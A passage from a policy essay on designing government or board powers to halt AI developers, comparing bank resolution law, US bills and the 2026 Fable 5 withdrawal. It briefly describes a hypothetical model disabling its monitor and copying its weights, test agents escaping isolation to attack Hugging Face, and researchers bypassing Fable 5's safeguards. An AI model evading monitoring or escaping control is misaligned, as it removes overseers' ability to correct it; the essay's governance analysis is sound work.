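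*The End of Market Discipline?*, an earlier paper by Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton, found much less change, using data on American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. Spreads rose with risk for most financial firms but hardly at all for the largest, and investors still expected government support after the Dodd-Frank Act passed. The data end before the FDIC had explained how it would use Title II and before banks had to issue loss-absorbing debt, so the two papers could both be right. Perhaps investors did not react to the new law at first but responded later, when they could see how it would work and which bonds would take losses.

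The Financial Stability Board's own 2021 evaluation fell between the two. It found that the reforms had made resolution more credible and that the large banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared.

All three predate March 2023, which showed how poorly prices can predict what officials will do. Investors had apparently expected a resolution of Credit Suisse, and on 15 March some of its AT1 bonds were trading at 23% of face value. The threat of resolution was credible in the sense that matters for a halt power, but officials did not carry it out. Prices reflect what investors believe officials will do, and investors have no special knowledge of what a cabinet will decide in a crisis.

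### Does a resolution law amount to a guarantee?

Critics of Title II argue that it makes rescues more likely. They point to the FDIC's credit line at the Treasury and its freedom to treat some creditors better than others of the same rank. Lenders may conclude that the government will not let certain firms collapse, and lend to them too cheaply. The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to repeal Title II, largely for this reason, but the bill never became law. In 2018 the Treasury recommended keeping Title II as a last resort while narrowing the FDIC's freedom to favor particular creditors.

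The critics are right that a resolution law contains a promise, since it is designed to keep payments and deposits going. If parent-company bondholders thought the law protected them too, banks should have been able to borrow from them more cheaply, relative to the banks' risk. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu find that this borrowing became more expensive relative to risk. The objection is much stronger for depositors and short-term lenders, whom these laws usually protect to prevent runs. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors were protected even though the ordinary rules excluded them, and large depositors elsewhere will have noticed.

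A fund that kept hospitals connected while an AI developer was halted might reassure the hospitals without helping the developer's owners. But if the fund also paid the developer's chip leases in full, lenders could treat those leases as being as safe as government debt, and the developer could sign more of them. The fund's payments would have to come with losses for someone who could have prevented the danger.

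### Existing, prepared and chosen

Authorities had the power to impose losses in all of these cases, and Swiss officials had prepared in detail to use it. FINMA believes the finished order gave Credit Suisse a strong incentive to accept the merger, since refusing meant facing the order. But the bank's board held out for three times the first offer, which suggests that it did not find the threat overwhelming.

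In both Spain and Switzerland, the failing bank was sold to a stronger one. The Spanish sale took place inside the resolution procedure, so the shareholders got nothing. Swiss law also allowed a sale within resolution, but FINMA had not planned one for a bank of this size, so when officials decided they wanted a buyer, they had to go outside the procedure. The designer of a halt power should ask what its holder would want to use under pressure, and prepare that. A board will probably want something milder than a full stop, such as a pause that the developer agrees to. If only the full stop has been prepared, the board will negotiate the milder option in a hurry, and the developer will largely set its terms.

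The alternative to a halt also needs limits. Swiss officials could add guarantees to make the merger more attractive, and Italian officials could use a public-interest test to leave the strict procedure. Someone deciding whether to halt an AI developer will have an even easier alternative, which is to accept the company's promise to fix the problem within a few weeks. Accepting the promise causes no disruption that day and will nearly always look better than a halt. The rules could state in advance what such a promise must contain to replace a halt, for instance that the dangerous model stays offline until an outside evaluator confirms the repair.

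Finally, FINMA's report gives the lack of precedent as a reason not to attempt the restructuring, and since nobody attempted it, the next regulator will be able to give the same reason. The first halt of an AI developer will face the same objection, which will be strongest if that case is also the largest. A holder of the halting power that has already ordered a small halt, even a brief one affecting a single model, will at least have some evidence about how people react.

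## Deciding who may order a halt, and on what evidence

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model that a developer already sells and uses for its own research. In 6 of 200 controlled runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it and tries to copy its weights to an external server. Nobody has seen it do this outside a test. The evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 2%. The developer calls the test artificial and promises a fix within three weeks.

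Someone has to decide whether this finding is enough to order a halt. That decision tests a halt power better than an actual catastrophe would, because almost anyone would agree to act after one.

### One decider or several

A single decision-maker can act quickly and cannot blame anyone else for a failure to act. Requiring several people to agree protects against a rash or malicious order, but lets any one of them prevent a halt by doing nothing.

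The voting rule can matter a great deal. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each would sign a justified order 80% of the time and an unjustified one 10% of the time.

| Who must sign | Justified halts that go ahead | Unjustified halts that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official, acting alone | 80% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| Any one of the three | 99% | 27% |

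On these figures, requiring two out of three officials to agree does better than relying on a single official on both counts, while requiring unanimity blocks almost half of the justified halts.

Real officials are unlikely to decide independently, though. Three ministers who serve the same president will tend to give way together, and so will three directors who hear from the same investors. Their three votes may be worth little more than one. Who appoints the deciders, and who can dismiss them, probably matters more than how many there are. A company could give one vote to a safety expert who owns no shares. A government could give one to an official with a fixed term, but that became harder in the United States in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended protections against dismissal for agency officials.

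Longer halts can also require more signatures. If any one official could stop a developer for three days, and a second had to agree to extend the halt, 99% of justified halts in the example would start and 90% would continue. Most unjustified ones would end after three days, but even a three-day stop to all of Anthropic's sales would cost about $540 million in revenue, at its third-quarter rate.

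### A fixed trigger or judgment

A fixed trigger is the most direct answer to time inconsistency, because it settles the decision before anyone is under pressure. Bank regulators have tried it. In the 1980s, American supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with rules known as prompt corrective action, which force supervisors to take tougher steps as a bank's capital falls:

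- When total capital falls below 8% of risk-weighted assets, the bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital.
- Below 6%, the supervisor must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell new shares or change its managers.
- When tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, the supervisor generally has 90 days to close the bank or document why another course would work better.

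The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in 2011. More than 300 banks had failed since the financial crisis began, costing the deposit insurance fund nearly $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the fund money. The main reason was that capital lags behind other signs of trouble, because bad loans and poor management take time to reduce it. By the time a bank's capital falls, it may be too late to save it. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized in its last accounts before it failed.

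Judgment does not look much better in the audit. Supervisors had often noticed the problems early and had the discretion to act before capital fell, but they did not use it consistently.

Deaths and financial damage are evidence about an AI developer in the way that capital levels are evidence about a bank, since both are fairly easy to verify but reveal problems late. Test results come earlier but are easier to dispute, and a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass.

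Ansgar Walther and Lucy White, in *Rules versus Discretion in Bank Resolution* (2020), give another argument for fixed rules. In their model, the regulator knows more about a bank than its creditors do. If the regulator has discretion and imposes heavy losses, creditors infer that it has seen something bad, and they run. The regulator foresees this and imposes losses that are too small. A rule that requires heavy losses after bad public news avoids the problem, because following the rule reveals nothing new. A surprise halt could alarm an AI developer's staff and customers in the same way. If a published test failure triggered the halt, they would have less reason to wonder what the holder of the power was hiding.

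Central banks have sometimes taken the opposite approach, called constructive ambiguity, and refused to say in advance whether they would rescue a failing bank. The economist Xavier Freixas found in 1999 that a central bank's best policy may be to rescue only some banks, chosen unpredictably, so that no banker can count on help. But he also found that if a bank's failure would do society too much harm, the best policy is always to rescue it. Ambiguity therefore works least well for the largest firms, which are the most important ones for a halt power to influence.

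It seems better to publish the conditions and consequences of a halt and keep only the exact test questions secret. If a condition is vague, a holder of the power who is under pressure can easily avoid ordering a halt by finding that the condition has not been met. Vagueness does have some advantages. A developer that does not know exactly where the limit is has less reason to work right up to it, and even a vague threat could be enough to make its owners install a cheap safeguard, though probably not an expensive one.

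The most promising compromise is a fixed trigger that forces a decision instead of a halt. If an evaluator reported a finding from a published list, the holder of the power would have perhaps 72 hours to order a halt or publish its reasons for refusing. The holder could still act earlier on its own judgment. The 90-day rule for nearly insolvent banks works roughly this way. A board could adopt this kind of trigger without waiting for a law. Somebody would then have to sign any decision not to halt, and defend it if it turned out badly.

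### Court approval before or after

A court can approve a halt before it starts or review it afterwards. Anthropic favors prior approval in a draft bill it has been circulating in Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favors later review. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would let an official's order take effect immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

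Requiring a judge's approval first protects a developer from losing days of business to a baseless order. Approval can be quick, as Title II gives a judge only 24 hours to rule on the takeover of a bank. But a judge with one day to assess a disputed model test may well refuse, and a model that is trying to escape could succeed within that day. For a first order lasting a few days, it seems better to let the halt begin immediately and have a judge review it afterwards. The longer the halt, the stronger the case for requiring the government to persuade a judge before extending it.

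The standard of proof may matter more than the timing. Judges often ask whether harm is likely, and a disaster with a 2% chance of happening is unlikely by ordinary standards. But in the earlier invented example, a 2% chance of a $5 trillion loss was enough to justify a halt if the reaction was small. A judge who read "imminent" as "probable" would block that halt. ARI would require "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm, which in American law means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. This sets a fairly low bar for the quality of the evidence but does not specify how small a chance of harm is enough. A statute should say explicitly that a small chance of a very large loss can count.

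### How long a halt lasts and who must justify it

The clearest worked example of time limits is the emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would work like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing within the department. The Secretary, who has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, must decide within 30 days of the request.
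3. The Secretary can then replace the provisional order with a final one, which lasts 90 days.
4. To renew it, for up to 90 days at a time, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that point.

No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. A court can cancel the final order only under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard or because it breaks the law. A developer could therefore be shut down for 45 days with no outside check on the evidence. Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in revenue from a complete stop of that length.

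The time limits are also tight for the government. If the developer waited until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the halt would end, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts. A two-year halt would need seven renewals, and lobbyists could organize around each renewal date.

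An important choice is whether a halt ends or continues if nobody acts. Under the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, it eventually ends. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu, it continues. Its orders have no expiry date, and a developer's petition fails if the Secretary of Homeland Security does not answer it within five days. Default expiry protects well against a halt that officials have forgotten or no longer believe in. But it also lets a holder of the power who is worn down by pressure end a justified halt without announcing it.

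One solution is to shift the burden of proof as the halt goes on. At the start, the government has made the accusation and should have to support it. After a few months, the developer knows far more about whether its repair works, so it should have to show that the danger has passed. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since each order must state the conditions for lifting it and the Secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. But the order lapses after 90 days unless there is a new finding, even if the developer has repaired nothing.

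Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

### What the current proposals would permit

In early December 2026, every general power to halt a model in the United States was still a proposal. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate's version has no public text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting it. Semafor called it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, but in October Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and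 have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Review | Duration | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A listed incident that has already happened outside testing | Petition to the Secretary, then an appeals court | No limit | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Hearing in the department, then a court once the order is final | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | House bill, in committee |
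| Senate draft | The government, with details undecided | A model judged unsafe | Federal court | Undecided | No public text |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk on a similar scale to the FRONTIER Act | The judge decides first | As the court orders | Under revision |
| ARI blueprint | Senior officials in named posts | Present or imminent severe harm | A court, if the order is to last beyond 72 hours | 72 hours, then until the court rules or a fixed period ends | Advocacy proposal |
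| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Action that is "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts, afterwards | No fixed limit | In force, with fines since August |

State laws add little. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but gives nobody the power to stop a model.

The proposals would treat the invented finding very differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would not permit any order, because it requires an incident that has already occurred and doesn't count behavior in structured tests. Officials would have to wait for the model to try to escape from a real customer's system. Outside testing, the bill's definition of an incident is very broad. It includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover an office assistant that cheats on a routine task. The main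 protection is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, but the bill gives officials no power to order those steps on the basis of a warning.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could halt a model within days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the licensed evaluators who check the largest developers must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The bill defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending", so a small chance of disaster that already exists may qualify even if the disaster could be months away. The Secretary could skip advance notice if there is no time, and could stop internal use as well as sales.

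However, nothing would oblige the Secretary to act on the evaluator's report. Congress would hear about every order but not about refusals to issue one. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would implement the power. The bill would therefore make a timely halt possible, but not much more likely under pressure.

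ARI's blueprint fits the finding best. Officials could act the same day, and a judge would see the evidence soon afterwards. ARI also proposes that development or deployment should stop until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. The developer's claim that the test was artificial would then be a reason to pause. But anyone able to start a dispute could stop a model, so the rule would need to limit whose objections count.

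Anthropic's draft would permit a halt if the judge accepted that a 2% risk was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. That seems right for government orders, because the draft would also bar every other department and official from suspending a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates. The Senate draft may not help with this finding, because the reported power is to block releases and this model is already on sale.

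The European Commission could act without predicting a number of deaths, so its trigger is the most flexible. But it would normally begin with an evaluation and talks, and it can close a case by making a company's promises binding. If it made the developer's offer of a three-week fix binding, the model could stay on sale. It is also unclear whether the power covers a model that a developer only uses internally.

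The American fines look small compared with the cost of obeying a halt order. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $10 million a day is under 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million is about 11%. The FRONTIER Act also allows up to ten years in prison for willful violations, which executives would probably take far more seriously.

### The danger of a power that is easy to use

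An official who can stop a company overnight can also use the threat to win an unrelated argument. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why developers take this risk seriously. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, his department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

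Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won a preliminary victory in California on 26 March (Faegre Drinker, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*). In August the California judge ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing permitted military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

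Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, so this was not a halt, and a government may choose its own suppliers. The Washington ruling also makes it too simple to call the whole affair an abuse. But the affair shows how slow review can be. The 180 days for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so even a victory there would have come after the deadline.

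The dispute also cast doubt on the motive for the June export-control order. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. CEPA, a think tank, complained that officials had used a legal tool meant for foreign adversaries against a company that was already suing them. The security concern may have been genuine, but outsiders had no reliable way to tell.

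Other critics object to kill switches in general. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The bills now specify fairly well who would decide, but the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the scope and justification very open. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* makes a technical objection, comparing compulsory shutdown mechanisms to a 1990s government plan for encryption chips that officials could unlock. A mechanism built for officials may also be a target for attackers. This is a good reason to secure any shutdown mechanism, but it has less force against the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which is a legal order to the company.

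### Why fear of abuse leads developers to resist every halt

Fear of arbitrary halts can harm safety even if none ever happens. In the earlier invented example, a halt costs the owners $80 billion, and a $5 billion safeguard removes any good reason for one. If the owners expect only justified halts, they install the safeguard and have no reason to oppose the power to halt. If they also expect a 10% chance of an arbitrary halt whatever they do, they still install the safeguard, but they face an expected loss of $8 billion that it cannot prevent. They would pay up to that amount for lawyers, lobbyists or contracts that made any halt impossible, including a justified one.

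Those defenses would work just as well against a justified order. Even a careful developer has reason to oppose the whole power, because it has no way to block only the orders of bad ministers.

Developers may also share less evidence. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, warns that companies may cooperate less and disclose fewer flaws if doing so exposes them to recalls. A finding like the evaluator's in the invented example depends on access that the developer could have made harder to get. Employees who might have supported a justified halt may also side with management if they suspect a political motive.

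Some developers accept the principle of a halt power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have the legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein recounts. It is hard to provide that protection without giving a developer a way to delay every order.

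Maldonado proposes written notice, a chance to respond and repair the flaw, fixed timelines, an appeal and proportionate remedies. Most of these would do little to hinder a justified halt. Officials gave their evidence orally in June, and writing it down would have taken them perhaps a few hours. Requiring a chance to repair the flaw before a halt is riskier, because the model stays in use while the developer works. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets the Secretary skip that step in an emergency, as long as the Secretary gives the reason in writing and the developer gets its chance afterwards.

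Maldonado would also require the government to show that a dangerous ability is not already available in foreign or openly downloadable models. Evidence of this would help show how much a halt would achieve, but it would make a poor legal requirement. If two models had the same dangerous ability, each could be a reason not to halt the other, and the government would have to win an argument about every comparable model before acting on one.

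Making one procedure the only lawful route is a better protection, because it stops officials from searching for whichever law is easiest to use. The FRONTIER Act would impose this limit even on the president, but only for actions justified by imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably cover another export-control order based on such a risk, but not a designation like the Pentagon's, which was justified on other grounds. Developers would still need the courts to protect them from retaliation by other means.

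It would be reasonable to limit a first halt to a few days, require written evidence that the developer sees at once, and have someone the decision-maker did not appoint review the order early. The decision-maker should also publish its refusals to halt, with secrets removed. Developers could then check whether it had treated a rival with a similar flaw the same way, which is hard if only the orders are public.

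## Stopping the dangerous activity while essential services continue

The scope of a halt matters more than its time limit, both to a hospital that relies on an AI model and to the person who has to sign the order. A time limit does little for a hospital that loses its model immediately. A narrower halt does less direct harm and gives fewer people a reason to fight it, so whoever holds the power is more likely to use it under pressure.

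In the earlier invented example, a full reaction raised the cost of halting the whole developer to $250 billion, while the halt would avoid $100 billion of expected harm. Suppose the holder could withdraw only the dangerous model, at a tenth of the cost, and that this removed 80% of the danger. Even with a full reaction, the withdrawal would cost $25 billion and avoid $80 billion of expected harm, so the holder would order it. The withdrawal would be worthwhile even if it removed just over a quarter of the danger.

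Narrow orders may also hold up better in court. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order, objecting that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department then issued a second moratorium with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In 2023, by contrast, the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature through a software update, and every car stayed on the road.

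### When a narrow halt misses the danger

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. Some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Withdrawing a model from the public would not have stopped the attack, because the agents came from an internal test.

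A withdrawal also fails if someone has already copied the model's weights, or if the older model that replaces it has the same flaw. The holder should therefore work out how the harm would happen and choose the smallest halt that would interrupt it. If the danger is a model that helps customers attack power grids, closing public access may be enough. If the model is trying to escape, the halt has to cover internal use, and probably any training run producing a more capable version.

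### The lesson prosecutors drew from Arthur Andersen

Milder measures can also become an excuse never to use stronger ones. In March 2002, American prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, because its staff had shredded documents about a client, the failed energy company Enron. Hundreds of other clients left before the trial ended. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm was no longer operating as a business.

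Prosecutors then increasingly made agreements in which a company pays a penalty and reforms itself, and they drop the charges if it complies. They made a few of these a year in the early 2000s and around 40 in 2007. In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion under such an agreement, after admitting failures that had let drug traffickers launder money through it. The following year the Attorney General, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. Boeing signed an agreement in 2021 over the fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. The Justice Department found in 2024 that Boeing had broken it, and in 2025 accepted another agreement without a conviction.

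The fear behind this leniency may have been exaggerated. Among public companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found none that had failed as a result. Andersen was unusually fragile because an auditor sells little besides its reputation. But that one collapse influenced prosecutors for two decades, and a ruinous first halt of an AI developer could make boards and ministers similarly cautious.

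The prosecutors' experience and the arithmetic support having a narrow option, but a developer may treat it as the worst that can happen. The holder can reduce that risk by announcing the next step when it orders the first. For example, the holder could state in the order that if the developer restores the model without permission, it will decide within 72 hours whether to stop internal use as well.

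### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence on narrow halts of AI is the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026. The company had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

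Within days, Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon passed its findings to the government on Thursday evening. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

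Amazon's part in this matters for stakeholder audits. An auditor would probably have listed Amazon among the companies most likely to resist a halt, because it has a stake in Anthropic.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a company source, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down and did not explain the threat. An export-control letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

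The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests that the government wanted this outcome. According to the official, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei realized that the models would have to go offline and called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to discuss it, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the rule about foreigners was probably just the most convenient legal tool for a complete withdrawal.

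All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its strongest general model before Fable 5. According to The State of AI, a news site, sessions already running on the withdrawn models failed with errors, and new requests went to a weaker model.

### Who was right about the danger

The government complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official said the company had known its safeguards could be bypassed and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials were already uneasy. A couple of weeks earlier, they had threatened export controls over a foreign company's access to an earlier Mythos model.

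Anthropic replied that it had told the government about the release in advance and met no objection. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

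Anthropic was describing what the technique had produced so far, while officials seem to have been worried about what an unusually capable model might produce with a better technique. One official said that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. The officials' concern was a reasonable basis for caution, but Amazon's report alone was weak evidence for it. If Anthropic's tests were right, users who switched to Opus 4.8 could still find the same vulnerabilities, so the withdrawal did little to stop the behavior that had prompted it.

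The models came back in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, rejected its first changes as inadequate, according to the US official. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

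By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8, so the fix still caused users minor inconvenience after the halt ended.

### What the withdrawal cost

The harm to customers is poorly documented. They had a few hours' notice at most, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives an idea of the work involved. A company had to find every internal tool that could call the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopted the newest model, and disable or redirect each one. Before switching to another model, it had to check whether its contracts, data rules or sector regulations required a review. It also had to record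 when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers were likely to depend on it yet. The same order a year later could have done far more damage. A holder who is unsure about a new model has a reason to act early, although the evidence is likely to be limited at that stage.

Anthropic's loss was modest. The news article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a slowdown in the company's revenue growth in June largely to the restrictions, and adds that growth has since rebounded. Second-quarter revenue was still more than $11.5 billion, over twice the first quarter's, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). By the end of July, annualized revenue was $65 billion.

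The fallback model explains much of this resilience. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) points out that Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models the order did not cover. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the units in which developers bill for text), twice the price of the Opus models, so Anthropic kept the customers who fell back to Opus but earned less from them. Even after Fable 5 returned, many businesses preferred cheaper models. Willison, a software developer, reproduces billing data from the payments company Ramp in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, well ahead of any other.

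The order had more effect on investors' fears. One forecaster, at FutureSearch, left the expected date of Anthropic's share sale almost unchanged but cut the chance of a sale by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered the 10th-percentile estimate of the company's value after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, so the feared delay did not happen. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar orders could recur and could damage its reputation with customers, staff and investors. It also mentioned possible "material revenue losses", but in reference to the government's actions in February, including the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

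Other developers seem to have become more cooperative. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic now acts as an implicit threat behind every such request. OpenAI already had a voluntary testing agreement with the government, so it might have agreed anyway. If the threat did persuade it, one 19-day halt made the power credible to a company that had not been halted. But the Center also complains that the government has never published the standards a model must meet, so developers may now fear officials and still not know which safeguards to build.

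The case shows that a government can order the withdrawal of a leading model, and that the developer can comply within hours and survive. Staff did not resign en masse, and no supplier is known to have left. Anthropic's leaders were contesting the order, which may have helped keep employees loyal. A board that halted the company over its leaders' objections could not count on that loyalty.

A wider halt might not go as well. The order, as Anthropic described it, did not restrict training and allowed American employees to keep using the models, so it is little evidence of how researchers would respond to a long pause in training.

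### What the developer has to separate beforehand

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it could not have obeyed a narrower order. A halt can only be as narrow as the developer's systems allow, so the developer has to build systems that support a narrow halt before one is ordered.

| Activity to stop | What can continue | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of one model | Older models | A fallback model with enough capacity |
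| One function, such as finding software flaws | The model's other uses | Filters that recognize those requests |
| Use by one group of people | Use by everyone else | Reliable checks on who each user is |
| Use inside the company | Sales to customers | Separate accounts and records for internal use |
| A training run | Existing services | Separate chips and staff, and recent saved copies |
| Agents acting on their own | Ordinary questions and answers | Permissions that staff can cancel for each agent |

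Some of these controls have drawbacks. For example, checking every user's nationality would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people. A designer should ask for the divisions that match plausible dangers and leave out those that merely give officials more ways to single people out.

A fallback model has to be good enough for essential work and free of the flaw that led to the halt. It also needs chips, but withdrawing a model frees the chips it was using. Opus 4.8 made a good fallback partly because it was already in daily use. Fable 5's classifiers had been sending blocked requests to it since the launch, so the route between the two models worked before the emergency. Developers normally retire old models to save money, so a board could require them to keep at least one earlier model available until its successor has been on sale for, say, six months.

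**Essential users.** Some customers will not be able to manage with the fallback. The holder should use the stakeholder audit to decide in advance who they are. In June, with the halt already under way, officials chose which organizations would get Mythos 5 back first, so each organization had a strong reason to lobby for a place.

A list of exemptions drawn up in advance would also attract lobbying. One safeguard is to require any customer seeking an exemption to try its fallback for a day and record what fails. Exemptions should also depend on the danger. It may be acceptable to let a hospital keep using a model that can be tricked into helping hackers, but if the model is trying to escape, every exemption gives it another chance to escape.

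### Keeping customers supplied when the company itself stops

Sometimes the halt has to cover the whole company, which puts its essential services at risk. Britain faced this problem in November 2021, when the energy supplier Bulb, which served around 1.6 million households, ran out of money. The regulator normally moves a failed supplier's customers to a competitor. But wholesale gas prices had risen above what suppliers could charge, so any rival that took on so many households would have lost a great deal of money.

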